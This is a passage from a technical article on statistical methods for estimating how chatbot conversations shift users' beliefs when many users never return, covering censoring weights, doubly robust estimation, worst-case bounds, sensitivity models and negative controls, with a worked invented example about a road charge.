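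Experimenters can do better because they can measure the most relevant feature in advance. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot representing the other political side. A week later, 924 of the 1,104 people due for a follow-up returned. The researchers modelled each person's chance of returning from their experimental group, age, gender, recruitment cohort, political extremity and, most usefully, their initial warmth towards the other side. Those who didn't return had started out 3.4 points warmer on a 100-point scale, a difference that chance could plausibly explain (p = 0.07). On average, each person who returned had to represent about 1.2 people. In the road-charge log, each user who continued has to represent 62.5 users, and nobody measured users' views beforehand.

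### What logs record about users

Before modern chatbots, researchers at Apple used weights to study whether an unhelpful reply from an assistant made people less likely to use it again. Xiu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants*, took one request from each of about 14,000 smartphone users in August 2021. Human reviewers judged about 80% of the assistant's replies helpful.

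People who get unhelpful replies may ask for different things or use the assistant less to begin with. To adjust for these differences, the team recorded the device and software version, the wording and length of the request, errors in transcribing it, its subject area, how many days the person had recently used the assistant, the day of the week and the time of day. They used these to estimate each person's chance of getting a helpful reply. They then applied *overlap weights*, which weight each person by their estimated chance of getting the other kind of reply. These weights can't exceed 1, which prevents extreme weights, but the result mainly describes people who could easily have got either kind of reply.

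After an unhelpful reply, people were less likely to have used the assistant again. The gap peaked at 3.2 percentage points at around 24 hours, was consistently significant from 8 to 65 hours, and was no longer significant after about a week. This is a causal estimate only if the recorded features capture everything that affects both the quality of the reply and the user's return. Xiu and colleagues left a sensitivity analysis for later work.

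They also calculated how departures could distort a satisfaction survey. If 60% of users are satisfied, and satisfied users are 30 percentage points more likely to return, a survey of active users will show 68% satisfied. But 30 points is roughly ten times the largest gap they measured. With a gap of 3.2 points, their formula gives 60.8%, so a single bad reply would barely affect the survey. The distortion becomes serious only if the effects of bad experiences accumulate.

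Chatbot companies record most of the same features, and their usefulness for weighting varies.

The topics a person has asked about before are probably the best predictor of whether they will bring up a road charge, since someone who has asked about council meetings is more likely to follow local politics. People with new accounts have no earlier topics, though.

**Account age and past activity** help predict who will keep writing. They may say little about political views.

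Speakers of different **languages** can hold different opinions, but analysts often keep conversations in only one. Kireyev, for example, kept only conversations that opened in English. Speakers of other languages then have no chance of appearing in the data, so reweighting cannot correct for their absence.

**Time** can show whether someone is asking during a commute or just after a news story. In Kireyev's largest samples, adding the calendar date changed the estimated effect of refusals by at most 0.13 percentage points, even though the refusal rate tripled during data collection. Kireyev still recommends including the date because doing so takes almost no effort.

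**Message style** predicted quitting in a second study by Xiu and colleagues, which followed 5,000 users for up to six months. They scored requests by *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely the wording is under a simple language model. "What is the weather" scores low, and a long or unusual question scores high. Among new users, those who soon quit averaged 10.6 and those who stayed averaged 7.5. The assistant was nearly three times as likely to give an unhelpful reply when perplexity was high as when it was low. Current chatbots can handle almost any wording, so style may predict quitting less well now.

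New users' perplexity started 30% above that of existing users and gradually fell to the same level. Xiu and colleagues attribute this partly to users leaving and partly to users learning to phrase requests in ways the assistant understood. A user's style in month six is therefore partly a product of the assistant, so adjusting for it is risky.

### Features that the chatbot has already changed

Suppose a company randomly gives reply X to 1,000 users and a warmer reply Y to another 1,000. Each group has 500 firm users, whose support for the road charge is 30, and 500 wavering users, whose support is 50. Neither reply changes anyone's view, and everyone writes back. Average support is 40 in both groups, so a simple comparison correctly shows no difference.

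Now suppose the analyst compares only users whose second messages have the same tone. After reply X, all the wavering users sound friendly and all the firm users sound curt. Reply Y is warm enough to make half of the firm users sound friendly too.

| Tone of second message | Average support after X | Average support after Y |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 50 (500 users) | 43.3 (750 users) |
| Curt | 30 (500 users) | 30 (250 users) |

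Y appears to lower support by 6.7 points among friendly users and by 4.2 points when averaged over both tones. The adjustment has created an apparent effect where none exists, because friendly users after Y include firm users who would have sounded curt after X.

Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins show in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* that this mistake has the same causal structure as informative stopping. In both cases the analyst conditions on a collider, such as the user's tone or whether the user writes again. Even a user's own words aren't a neutral record of what that user was like at the start because, as Fresh and Shin point out, what people write can change what they later believe.

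Tone can still help predict who leaves. If curt users rarely write a third message, the analyst can give more weight to those who do, separately for X and for Y, and then compare everyone who got X with everyone who got Y. Both groups average 40 again. The analyst has used tone to restore each group's original make-up, without comparing X and Y users who had the same tone. Censoring weights can therefore depend on messages written after an AI reply, whereas adjusting for those messages through ordinary regression or matching would introduce the bias.

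Topic weights are meant to describe people as they were before the topic came up, so they should rely on features the chatbot could not yet have affected. If the chatbot keeps suggesting questions about local politics, some uncommitted users will accept a suggestion and look politically engaged. A user's opening stance has the same problem, since earlier conversations may have shaped it.

### Text that predicts leaving too well

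Adding more features makes the missing-at-random assumption easier to believe, because the analyst can compare people who are alike in more ways. But *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that it also makes overlap harder to satisfy. One of its results is that if every user has between a 5% and a 95% chance of writing again, no model can predict who will do so with more than 95% accuracy. If a model does better, some users must fall outside that range. When views are missing, the problem comes from the users least likely to write again, because they need enormous weights.

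Of the 400 engaged topic raisers, 100 write again. If the analyst weights by user type alone, each of the 100 gets a weight of 4, and the effective sample size is 100. Suppose the analyst also uses a language model to classify the opening messages, and 300 of the 400 users seem to want a single fact. Only 3 of those 300 write again, compared with 97 of the other 100. The 3 then get a weight of 100 each, the 97 get a weight of about 1.03 each, and the effective sample size falls to about 5. The analyst may need the extra information, because people who want a single fact may respond differently from people who want an argument, but any estimate for the single-fact group would rest on only three people.

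Weighting would be impossible if none of the 300 had written again, because there would be nobody to weight. *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on data for drug safety models, notes that when the chance of being observed is zero, researchers need assumptions or evidence from outside the data. There may also be a conceptual difficulty. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) says it is hard to know how to think about the outcome of something that could never have happened to a person. For a user who would never discuss politics with a chatbot, the question of how such a discussion would affect them makes sense only if someone could bring it about, for instance by having the chatbot start it.

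A partial remedy is to adjust for less of the text. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, study questions such as whether a polite email gets a faster response than a rude one. Adjusting for the whole email is impossible because the text determines whether it is polite. They train a language model to predict the response time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude, and adjust only for these two predictions. This keeps information that matters for the outcome and discards wording that reveals only the tone.

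For the road charge, a similar approach would keep whatever in a message predicts how far the user will shift, and ignore phrases like "quick question, my train's here" that predict only leaving. But the model would have to learn what predicts a shift from users who wrote again, and almost none of the 300 who wanted a single fact did.

### Matching known totals

An analyst who knows the size of each group in the population can use *post-stratification*, which doesn't require modeling anyone's chance of appearing in the data. Each person in the sample gets a weight equal to their group's size in the population divided by its size in the sample. If the company knows it has 8,000 uncommitted and 2,000 engaged users, the 60 uncommitted continuers each get a weight of 8,000 / 60 = 133.3 and the 100 engaged continuers each get 2,000 / 100 = 20, the same as before.

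Reweighting assumes that continuers in each group shift by the same amount on average as everyone else in it. Suppose the 20 uncommitted topic raisers who left did so because the reply hadn't moved them. Uncommitted topic raisers would then average 6 points instead of 8, but the analyst would still see only the 8-point shifts of those who continued, even if the group's exact size were known.

*Calibration* extends the idea to cases where the analyst knows several totals but not how they combine. For example, the analyst may know the number of new accounts and the number of evening users, but not the number of new accounts used in the evening. The analyst adjusts the weights until the weighted sample matches every known total. This can also correct mistakes in modelled weights, such as when a model puts the uncommitted users' chance of raising the charge at 0.5% instead of 1%. Without the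 correction, their weights double, the sample appears to represent 18,000 people instead of 10,000, and the estimate rises from 6.8 to 7.3.

Kallus and Santacatterina (2019), in *Optimal balancing of time-dependent confounders for marginal structural models*, develop a related method for treatments that change over time. They point out that when a true probability is close to zero, a small error in estimating it causes a large error in the weight. They therefore search directly for weights that balance the recorded features, without estimating the probabilities, and penalize extreme weights. They also extend the method to handle people who leave a study early. In their simulations, the method was more accurate than the usual weights.

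Calibration can fail when a combination of features matters. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 400 have new accounts and write in the evening, 400 have old accounts and write in the day, and 100 fall into each of the other two combinations. New evening users shift by 8 points and everyone else by 2, so the true average is 4.4. A sample with equal numbers from all four combinations would average 3.5. Half of the sample has new accounts and half writes in the evening, as in the population, so calibrating to those two totals would leave the 3.5 unchanged.

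### Combining weights with predictions

Instead of weighting the people whose later views are known, an analyst can predict the views of those who left. *Doubly robust* estimation does both. For each topic raiser, the analyst calculates

m(X) + (R / e(X)) × (Y − m(X)),

and then averages the results. X stands for the recorded features, m(X) is the predicted shift, e(X) is the estimated chance of writing again, Y is the actual shift, and R is 1 for users who wrote again and 0 for those who didn't. Someone who left contributes only the prediction. Someone who stayed also contributes the error in the prediction, multiplied by the censoring weight.

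Suppose the analyst knows each user's type but has a poor prediction model that expects everyone to shift by 5 points. It is 3 points too low for uncommitted users and 3 too high for engaged ones. With the right weights, the estimate is

5 + (60 × 1.33 × 3 − 100 × 4 × 3) / 480 = 3.0 points.

Now suppose the predictions are right but the weights are wrong, with everyone getting a weight of 3. The prediction errors are all zero, so the weights make no difference and the answer is again 3.0. Bang and Robins (2005) consider this property highly desirable because researchers so often get their models wrong, and an estimate of this kind needs only one of the two to be right. If both are wrong, the estimate is

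5 + (60 × 3 × 3 − 100 × 3 × 3) / 480 = 4.25 points,

the same as the raw average. That would happen if the log didn't record user type, because neither model could then tell the two groups apart. Double robustness protects against using the wrong formula for the recorded features, but it offers no protection when an important feature is missing.

Kireyev's study of the effect of refusals, which is later and larger than the Apple study, uses these methods to produce doubly robust estimates. Kireyev limits the estimated probabilities to between 2% and 98%, so no weight exceeds 50. An estimate counted as precise if it had at least 500 refusals, an effective sample size of at least 100 among the refused conversations, and a confidence interval no wider than 12 percentage points. Llama-2-13b-chat did not meet these criteria, partly because nearly half of its risky prompts had an estimated refusal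 chance above 90%. Kireyev observes that the models with the strictest safeguards can be the hardest to study this way.

The doubly robust estimates typically differed by about 1 percentage point from estimates that matched similar prompts and from estimates that dropped prompts with extreme probabilities. But all these methods assume the recorded features capture everything relevant, so Kireyev doesn't treat their agreement as evidence for that assumption.

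Logs record whether users come back, so Kireyev and the Apple team needed weights only to make users who got different replies comparable. Someone studying beliefs would also need weights to account for users whose later views are missing, and would have no direct way to check those weights.

### Users who write when something has happened

The weights so far treat each user as either present or missing. Long histories raise another problem, because people may write about a topic mostly when they feel strongly about it. Suppose a woman's support for the road charge is 60 in ordinary weeks and 40 in weeks when she has to pay it. Over 40 ordinary weeks and 10 paying weeks, her support averages 56. If she mentions the charge in 4 of the ordinary weeks and 6 of the paying weeks, her average in the logs is 48, so she looks more opposed than she usually is.

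*Inverse-intensity weighting* corrects this by giving less weight to messages from times when a person is more likely to write. The analyst models the rate of writing at time t as

λ₀(t) × exp(γZ(t)),

where λ₀(t) is a background rate, Z(t) describes the person's circumstances and γ measures how strongly they affect the rate. Each message then gets a weight of 1 / exp(γZ(t)). The woman is six times as likely to write in a paying week, so those messages get a weight of one sixth, and the average becomes (4 × 60 + 1 × 40) / 5 = 56.

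Tompkins, Dubin and Wallace (2024) list the method's assumptions in *On Flexible Inverse Probability of Treatment and Intensity Weighting*. The timing of messages must be unrelated to the person's view once the analyst accounts for the recorded circumstances. The analyst must also know those circumstances at all times, including when the person is silent. A hospital may know a patient's age and diagnosis between visits, but a chatbot company won't know that the woman paid the charge in a week when she didn't mention it.

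The method also assumes that people don't leave for good because of their views. Tompkins and colleagues simulated studies in which people did, and the estimates were biased. Adding censoring weights, as other researchers had proposed, didn't fix the problem. The same problem would arise in a chatbot log if people stopped mentioning the road charge once they accepted it. There would be no later messages to weight, and the log would still record them as opponents.

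The time between conversations can be informative too. *Considerations for Estimating Causal Effects of Informatively Timed Treatments* (Oganisian, 2025) studies chemotherapy patients who start a second course when they have recovered enough from the first. Patients who recover quickly tend to live longer, and the speed of their recovery also affects which drug they get next. In simulations, weights that ignored the waiting time produced an estimate off by about 9%, or by 214% when some patients also dropped out. Including the waiting time reduced the error to less than 1% in both cases.

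Someone who returns to a chatbot an hour after an argument about the road charge may similarly differ from someone who returns three weeks later, both in their views and in the replies they get to their next messages. An analyst can include the time between conversations in the weights if the log has timestamps, but LMSYS-Chat-1M has none.

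## Bounds and sensitivity analysis for what was not observed

Weighting gives the right answer only if later views are missing at random, which an analyst can't confirm from a log. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, describes two ways to proceed. To produce bounds, an analyst works out every answer the data alone allow, then adds assumptions one at a time and reports how far each one narrows the range. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst starts with assumptions strong enough to give a single number, then relaxes the most doubtful ones.

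### Worst-case bounds

Of the 480 users who raised the road charge, 160 wrote again and shifted by 4.25 points on average. Nobody knows how far the other 320, the silent users, shifted. Suppose the analyst is willing to say only that each of them shifted by somewhere between −10 and 20 points. The lowest and highest possible averages for all 480 are then

(160 × 4.25 + 320 × (−10)) / 480 = −5.25 points and

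(160 × 4.25 + 320 × 20) / 480 = 14.75 points.

In general,

lower bound = P(R = 1) × E[Y | R = 1] + P(R = 0) × y_min,

and the upper bound is the same with y_max in place of y_min. Here Y is a user's shift, R is 1 for users whose later view is in the log and 0 for the rest, P is the share of users, and y_min and y_max are the smallest and largest shifts the analyst allows. The width of the range is the share of missing users times the distance from y_min to y_max, in this case two thirds of 30, or 20 points. For a yes-or-no outcome the width is simply the share missing.

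The economist Charles Manski proposed bounds of this kind for selectively observed data in *Anatomy of the Selection Problem* (1989). According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the statistician William Cochran had tried the same idea on surveys in 1953 but gave it up because the results were so conservative.

The limits of −10 and 20 are already an assumption. On a scale from 0 to 100, a shift could be anything from −100 to 100, which would put the average for the 480 between −65 and 68. The shifts count as influence only because nobody in the invented population would have moved without the conversation. With real users, the analyst also doesn't know what each person would have thought without it. The textbook shows that if an analyst assumes only the limits of the scale, the bounds on an average causal effect are 100 points apart, the full width of the scale. That is half the width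 possible before seeing any data, and the range always includes zero.

Sampling error widens the bounds further. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023) estimates how reviewers would rate their own expertise if a conference assigned papers differently. Some ratings were missing because the original policy never paired those reviewers and papers, or because reviewers dropped out. The researchers filled the gaps with the lowest possible rating and then with the highest, and widened the resulting range using a confidence interval that Manski developed with Guido Imbens. If the 480 topic raisers are a random sample from a much larger group, the same procedure widens −5.25 to 14.75 into roughly −5.8 to 15.3. A log 100 times as large would cut the extra half point at each end to about 0.05, but the original bounds would still be 20 points apart. Only a smaller share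 of silent users, or a further assumption about them, can narrow that gap.

### What narrows the range

Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption about the silent users | Average shift of all 480 |
|---|---|
| Each shifted by between −10 and 20 points | −5.25 to 14.75 |
| None moved away from the chatbot's position | 1.4 to 14.75 |
| On average they shifted no more than continuers | 1.4 to 4.25 |
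| The same is true within each type of user | 1.4 to 3.0 |
| Within each type they shifted exactly as much as continuers | 3.0 |

The assumption in the second row fails if the chatbot annoys some people into opposing the charge. The third row's assumption fails if people stop writing because the reply has settled the matter for them. For example, if the 300 silent engaged users had shifted by 6 points each instead of 2, the true average would be 5.5, above the maximum of 4.25 calculated under that assumption. The fourth row requires records of who is engaged, and the last row makes the same missing-at-random assumption as the weights.

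The table illustrates Manski's principle, quoted in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023), that inferences become less credible as their assumptions become stronger. The paper also develops a method that turns a model of people's outcomes into bounds, which are as narrow as possible if the model is good, and wider but still valid if it is poor. This would suit a language model's guesses about how users respond, but a method of this kind can't replace information about the silent users.

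### Limiting how unequal the weights can be

Another approach is to reweight the continuers without claiming to know the right weights. In 2013 Peter Aronow and Donald Lee worked out how far an average can move if the analyst limits only how unequal the weights are. As Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017) explain in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, the upper bound is the largest possible value of

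Σ wᵢYᵢ, subject to Σ wᵢ = 1 and max(wᵢ) / min(wᵢ) ≤ γ,

where Yᵢ is the shift of continuer i, wᵢ is that person's weight, Σ means adding up over all continuers, and γ is the largest ratio between two weights that the analyst allows. The lower bound is the smallest possible value under the same limits.

Suppose no continuer deserves more than three times another's weight. The average is highest when the 60 people who shifted by 8 points get the triple weight, and lowest when the 100 who shifted by 2 points get it:

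(60 × 3 × 8 + 100 × 2) / 280 = 5.86 points and

(60 × 8 + 100 × 3 × 2) / 360 = 3.0 points.

The true average for topic raisers is right at the lower end of the range because the correct censoring weights are 4 for engaged users and 1.33 for uncommitted ones, a ratio of exactly 3. With γ at 2, the range would be 3.4 to 5.3 and would exclude the true average. The right γ also depends on which group of users the analyst wants the average for. To represent all 10,000 users, an uncommitted user who continued must get 6.7 times the weight of an engaged one, so the range of 3.0 to 5.86 excludes the true average of 6.8.

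People's chances of writing again may be easier to think about than weights. *Sample-constrained partial identification with application to selection bias* (2019) starts from limits on each person's chance of being in the sample. If every topic raiser had between a 20% and an 80% chance of writing again, weights would run from 1.25 to 5, a ratio of 4, and the average would lie between 2.8 and 6.2. The 160 weights must also add up to 480 people, which narrows the range for the average to between 2.9 and 5.75.

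However large γ is, the average stays between the smallest and largest shifts in the log, here 2 and 8. If the replies had turned 100 people against the charge and none of them wrote again, no choice of γ would reveal it. Worst-case bounds allow for such people, so an analyst who suspects a backlash needs those bounds as well.

Miratrix and colleagues worry, conversely, that these ranges are too wide. The extreme averages come from giving one weight to everybody above some cut-off and another to everybody below it, which implies an implausibly abrupt break in the population's outcomes at that point. They rule out such populations by making assumptions about the shape of the outcome distribution. Their example uses 847 students from the Aymara, an indigenous minority in northern Chile, who took a university entrance test in mathematics and averaged 502. With γ at 9, the average if every Aymara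 student had taken the test lies between 410 and 591. Assuming that scores are symmetric around the middle narrows this range to 426 to 578, while a weaker assumption about shape gives 414 to 589.

Neither gain is large, and symmetry would be hard to defend for shifts in belief, because most people's beliefs probably change very little after a conversation and a few people's change a lot, mostly in the direction the chatbot argued.

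### The marginal sensitivity model

Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya (2017), in *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*, limit only the part of the weights that the recorded features leave unexplained. Let e(x) be the chance of writing again for users with recorded features x, and e(x, y) the chance for users with those features who also shifted by y points. Their *marginal sensitivity model* requires that

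1/Λ ≤ [e(x, y) / (1 − e(x, y))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ.

Each bracket converts a chance into odds. So knowing how far someone shifted can multiply or divide their odds of writing again by at most Λ. If Λ is 1, the shift makes no difference and later views are missing at random. (Rosenbaum's gamma instead compares the odds of two matched people.)

If the log doesn't record who is engaged, every topic raiser has a one in three chance of writing again, or odds of 1 to 2. With Λ at 2, the true odds could be between 1 to 4 and 1 to 1, which means a chance between 20% and 50% and a weight between 5 and 2. The average is then between 3.2 and 5.6 points, which just excludes the true 3.0. A Λ of about 2.3 would include it. If the log does record type, a Λ of 2 gives a range of 2.5 to 3.7. Better records improve the result here because they leave less for Λ to cover, whereas γ limits the whole difference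 in weights, including the part that recorded features explain.

The extremes are quick to compute even for a large log. The analyst sorts continuers by their shifts, gives everyone above a cut-off the highest weight their features allow and everyone below it the lowest, and tries every cut-off. To account for sampling error, the analyst resamples the log many times with replacement and finds the two extremes in each sample. A 95% interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the low extremes to the 97.5th percentile of the high ones. Zhao and colleagues recommend reporting both this interval and the narrower range from the original data, so that readers can separate uncertainty about the assumption from sampling error.

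### Assuming that silent users shifted less

Many readers will find it hard to say whether odds could plausibly double. A *pattern-mixture model* avoids the question by describing outcomes separately for people with and without recorded views, then combining the two groups in proportion to their size. The simplest version is *delta adjustment*, in which the analyst assumes that silent users shifted by d points less than continuers of the same type. For the 480 topic raisers,

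average shift = 3.0 − (320 / 480) × d = 3.0 − ⅔d.

If d is 1.5, the average is 2.0. The average falls to zero at d = 4.5. This value is the *tipping point*, where the conclusion that the chatbot moved people towards the charge no longer holds.

A value of 4.5 implies that the 20 silent uncommitted users would have shifted by 3.5 points instead of 8, which is easy to believe. It also implies that the 300 silent engaged users would have shifted by −2.5 points, so most of the people who read the reply would have moved against the charge. Weak persuasion alone can't produce this, since the average shift stays at 1.4 or more as long as nobody moves backwards. So 4.5 is plausible only if the chatbot provokes people into moving backwards. None of the 160 continuers did, but this is weak evidence, because people annoyed by a reply may be the quickest to leave.

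Experiments that tracked people who dropped out can suggest values for d. In the Trump experiment by Costello, Rabb and colleagues, the immediate effect was 4.5 points smaller among people who skipped the follow-up than among those who returned. That gap happens to equal the tipping point, but the effects in that experiment were much larger than 3 points. If the same finding is applied as a proportion, silent users shifted half as far as continuers of their type, and the average would be 2.2 points. The gap in the team's other experiment was only 1.1 points, and neither gap was statistically significant. An analyst who borrows such a value should try it both as a difference and as a proportion.

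A high tipping point isn't always reassuring. If the log doesn't show who is engaged, the estimate starts at 4.25 and reaches zero only when d is 6.4. The result looks harder to overturn than before, even though the starting estimate is now wrong by 1.25 points.

With a single d, an analyst also can't see which missing users matter most. Lowering the assumed shift by one point for all silent engaged users lowers the average by 0.63, but doing the same for all silent uncommitted users lowers it by only 0.04. An analyst with money to track down a few silent users should spend nearly all of it on the engaged ones.

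### Comparing two replies

Smith and VanderWeele (2018), in *Bounding Bias Due to Selection*, derive limits for comparisons between groups. In the earlier example, 40% of those who wrote again after reply X agreed with the road charge, compared with 52% after the blunter reply Y, although neither reply changed anyone's view. The observed ratio is 0.52 / 0.40 = 1.3, and the true ratio is 1. Smith and VanderWeele show that

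observed ratio / true ratio ≤ [U₁S₁ / (U₁ + S₁ − 1)] × [U₀S₀ / (U₀ + S₀ − 1)].

The subscript 1 stands for users who got Y and 0 for those who got X. The other symbols describe a hidden factor that affects who stays, in this case whether a user is firm or wavering:

- U₁ and U₀ are the number of times likelier agreement is at the factor's most favourable level than at its least favourable, among users who got each reply. Since 60% of wavering and 20% of firm users agree, both are 3.
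- S₁ is the largest ratio by which any level of the factor is commoner among those who stayed after Y than among those who left. Wavering users are 80% of those who stayed and 20% of those who left, so S₁ is 4.
- S₀ is the largest ratio by which any level is commoner among those who *left* after X than among those who stayed. Both groups are half wavering, so S₀ is 1.

The right-hand side is then (12 / 6) × (3 / 3) = 2. Selection could have inflated the ratio by a factor of at most 2, and the actual factor was 1.3. The formula requires that, among users who got the same reply and have the same level of the hidden factor, agreement is unrelated to who stays. The formula applies when selection makes the ratio too high. If selection makes the ratio too low, the analyst swaps the labels of the two replies.

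An analyst who can't guess four values can calculate how large they would all have to be, if they were equal, to explain the result away. For an observed ratio RR, the answer is

√RR + √(RR − √RR),

which is 1.54 when RR is 1.3. If one of the values is smaller, as S₀ is here, others must be larger.

The formula is most helpful when effects are huge. One of Smith and VanderWeele's examples is a Brazilian study in which Zika infection during pregnancy multiplied the odds of microcephaly, an abnormally small head, by 73. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. For selection bias to explain the whole result, all four values would have to be 16.6, which is very unlikely. Effects of AI persuasion are much smaller. If 45% of continuers agree after one reply and 40% after another, the ratio is 1.125, and values of 1.31 would be enough to explain it. Many ordinary differences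 between people are stronger than that, so the formula will rarely rule out selection bias as the explanation for a modest effect in a log.

These limits cover selection alone and assume no confounding or measurement error, but logs that depend on a classifier have measurement error too. *Multiple-bias sensitivity analysis using bounds* (2020) extends the approach to several biases at once and calculates one value that every parameter would have to reach for the biases together to explain a result.

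### Why a very large log can still be badly wrong

A company with millions of conversations may feel that these problems belong to small studies. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why they don't, using an identity that holds for any dataset:

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ.

Here f is the share of the population in the data, σ is the standard deviation of the outcome in the population, and ρ is the correlation, across the population, between the outcome and being in the data. This formula is the covariance formula for topic selection, rewritten to separate the size of the data from their quality.

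If the 160 continuers are treated as a sample of all 480 topic raisers, f is one third, σ is 2.24 and ρ is 0.40, which gives the same error of 1.25 points as before. The number of people enters the identity only through f. If the company had 1,000 times as many users who behaved in the same way, the 160,000 continuers would still average 4.25. The usual 95% confidence interval would narrow from about ±0.45 points to about ±0.014, which would make the company far more certain of that average even though the error was still 1.25 points.

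Meng also calculates how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate average. When that number is small compared with the population, it is approximately

f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ².

Suppose a log covers 1% of a chatbot's 100 million users, and the correlation is only 0.05. The formula gives 4, so a million users are worth about as much as four picked at random. In the invented population, the 160 continuers are worth less than one. Their average misses the 6.8 for all users by 2.55 points, while the shift of a single random user would typically miss it by 2.4. (Kish's effective sample size, by contrast, ignores bias.)

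Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, found losses on this scale in real data when they compared three surveys with official counts of Americans who had had a first Covid-19 vaccine dose. By mid-May 2021, a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week was too high by 17 percentage points, and a Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was too high by 14. A carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points. In April, the Facebook survey was less accurate than a random sample of 10 people would have been.

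All three surveys used weights, but the Facebook survey's weights didn't include education or race. The large surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising, because their errors had been only a few points in January and grew later. A company that tracks opinions in its logs from month to month can't assume that the bias stays constant and cancels out, especially if news events change who asks.

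### Where the assumed values can come from

Meng points out that ρ can't be estimated from the sample, because everyone in it was recorded. The same is true of d, and of the parts of γ and Λ that concern unrecorded features. But outside evidence can make some values much easier to defend than others. Meng suggests borrowing from similar datasets where the true value later became known, as it does after an election. A company could do something similar if it had surveyed all the users who raised another local issue.

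A simple check is to leave a recorded feature out of the weights, see how far the estimate moves, and consider whether an unrecorded feature could matter more. Smith and VanderWeele likewise suggest using recorded features to approximate how strongly an unrecorded one could predict the outcome among the people in the data.

This comparison can be falsely reassuring if the log records only weak features. In the invented population, weighting on whether users have ever asked about local politics moves the estimate from 4.25 to 3.8. An analyst might allow for a hidden feature of the same strength and go no lower than 3.4, but the true average is 3.0. The comparison is more convincing when the recorded features include those expected to matter most, such as views that users stated before the topic came up.

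**A follow-up survey** provides evidence about the silent users themselves. Suppose the company contacts 40 of the 320 at random and all of them answer. They should average about 2.4 points, and combining them with the continuers gives

(160 × 4.25 + 320 × 2.375) / 480 = 3.0 points.

The 40 answers together get twice the weight of the 160 in the log because they represent twice as many people. Meng likewise argues for giving small, high-quality samples far more weight than they would get based on size alone.

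If only 20 of the 40 answer, half of the silent group is still unknown. Even so, the worst-case range for all 480, leaving out sampling error, shrinks from 20 points to 10 and now runs from −1.1 to 8.9. Real surveys will be less precise because people's ratings vary for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. If measured shifts had a standard deviation of 15 points, even 40 complete answers would leave the overall average uncertain by about 3 points either way. The survey also collects only later views, so the company still needs earlier views to subtract, unless it assigned replies at random and can compare the groups directly.

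**Negative control outcomes** are outcomes that the treatment can't change but that would differ between groups if selection had made the groups unlike each other. Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, used them to check experiments on simulated users, which are language models playing people. They gave a model a short description of a person, such as age and sex, and had the simulated person discuss a book or film with a chatbot that either praised or criticised it. They then asked the simulated person about fixed traits such as race, citizenship and political party. In a real experiment, the chatbot's opinion couldn't affect any of these. But with many of the models, the answers differed between the two conditions, so the comparison was no longer between the same simulated people.

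Lin and colleagues measured the difference with the *total variation distance*,

½ Σ |P(Z = z | A = 1, L) − P(Z = z | A = 0, L)|,

where Z is the control outcome, z is each of its possible values, A is the condition, L is the description given at the start, and Σ adds up over the values. The distance is 0 if the two groups are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common, though chance alone will keep it above 0 in a small sample.

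The mix of users who remain can change as some leave, even though a real user's race doesn't change during a chat. Suppose 80% of firm users and 20% of wavering users had previously asked about local politics, both among those who got reply X and among those who got reply Y. Among users who wrote again, 50% of those who got X had asked about it before, compared with 32% of those who got Y. This distance of 0.18 must reflect who stayed, since no reply can alter a user's past. The check also works in the harder version of the example, where 80% of users write again after either reply and comparing retention rates would not detect the difference. In that version, the shares are 50% and 42.5%.

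A control has to be unaffected by the treatment and sensitive to the hidden differences that matter. A user's brand of phone would meet the first requirement, but if firm and wavering users own the same phones, it would show no difference however bad the selection was. Lin and colleagues ran into both problems. In the book experiment, answers to some demographic questions barely differed between conditions, even though the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers specified more about each simulated user. Questions closer to the subject of the conversation were more sensitive, but the conversation could influence the answers. Finding no difference on an insensitive control is therefore weak evidence that selection is harmless.

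### Are wide bounds useless, and are the parameters arbitrary?

Cochran's complaint about worst-case bounds is fair for some questions. Suppose the analyst wants to know what the average shift would be if all 10,000 users discussed the road charge. No shift was recorded for 9,840 of them, so the bounds are −9.8 to 19.7. That range is too wide to base a decision on, since it is almost the same as the −10 to 20 that the analyst assumed at the start.

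Even then, a narrower answer would have to come from an assumption, because the log doesn't contain it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact predictions that rest on unsupported assumptions, and blames scientists and the public for rewarding strong conclusions. He also rejects the argument that researchers should pick the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, because he knows of no serious reason to think simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. For the road charge, the simplest hypothesis, that silent users are like continuers, gives the wrong answer of 4.25.

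The same bounds are narrow enough to inform some other decisions. The average influence across all users as they actually behave lies between −0.25 and 0.71 points, because the 9,520 who never discussed the charge each contribute zero. A regulator who would act only if the chatbot had moved average opinion by a full point can therefore decide not to act, without assuming anything about the silent users except the limits on their shifts.

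The other common objection, that an analyst can get any result by choosing γ, Λ or d, applies when the analyst reports only one value. An ordinary weighted estimate also depends on a choice, because it assumes that d is 0 and Λ is 1, which is rarely the most plausible assumption. Reporting the tipping point lets readers apply their own judgment, and this can sometimes settle an argument. Zhao and colleagues recount that in 1958 the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. A year later, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues answered that such a predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Few people found that likely, so the calculation strengthened the case that smoking was harmful.

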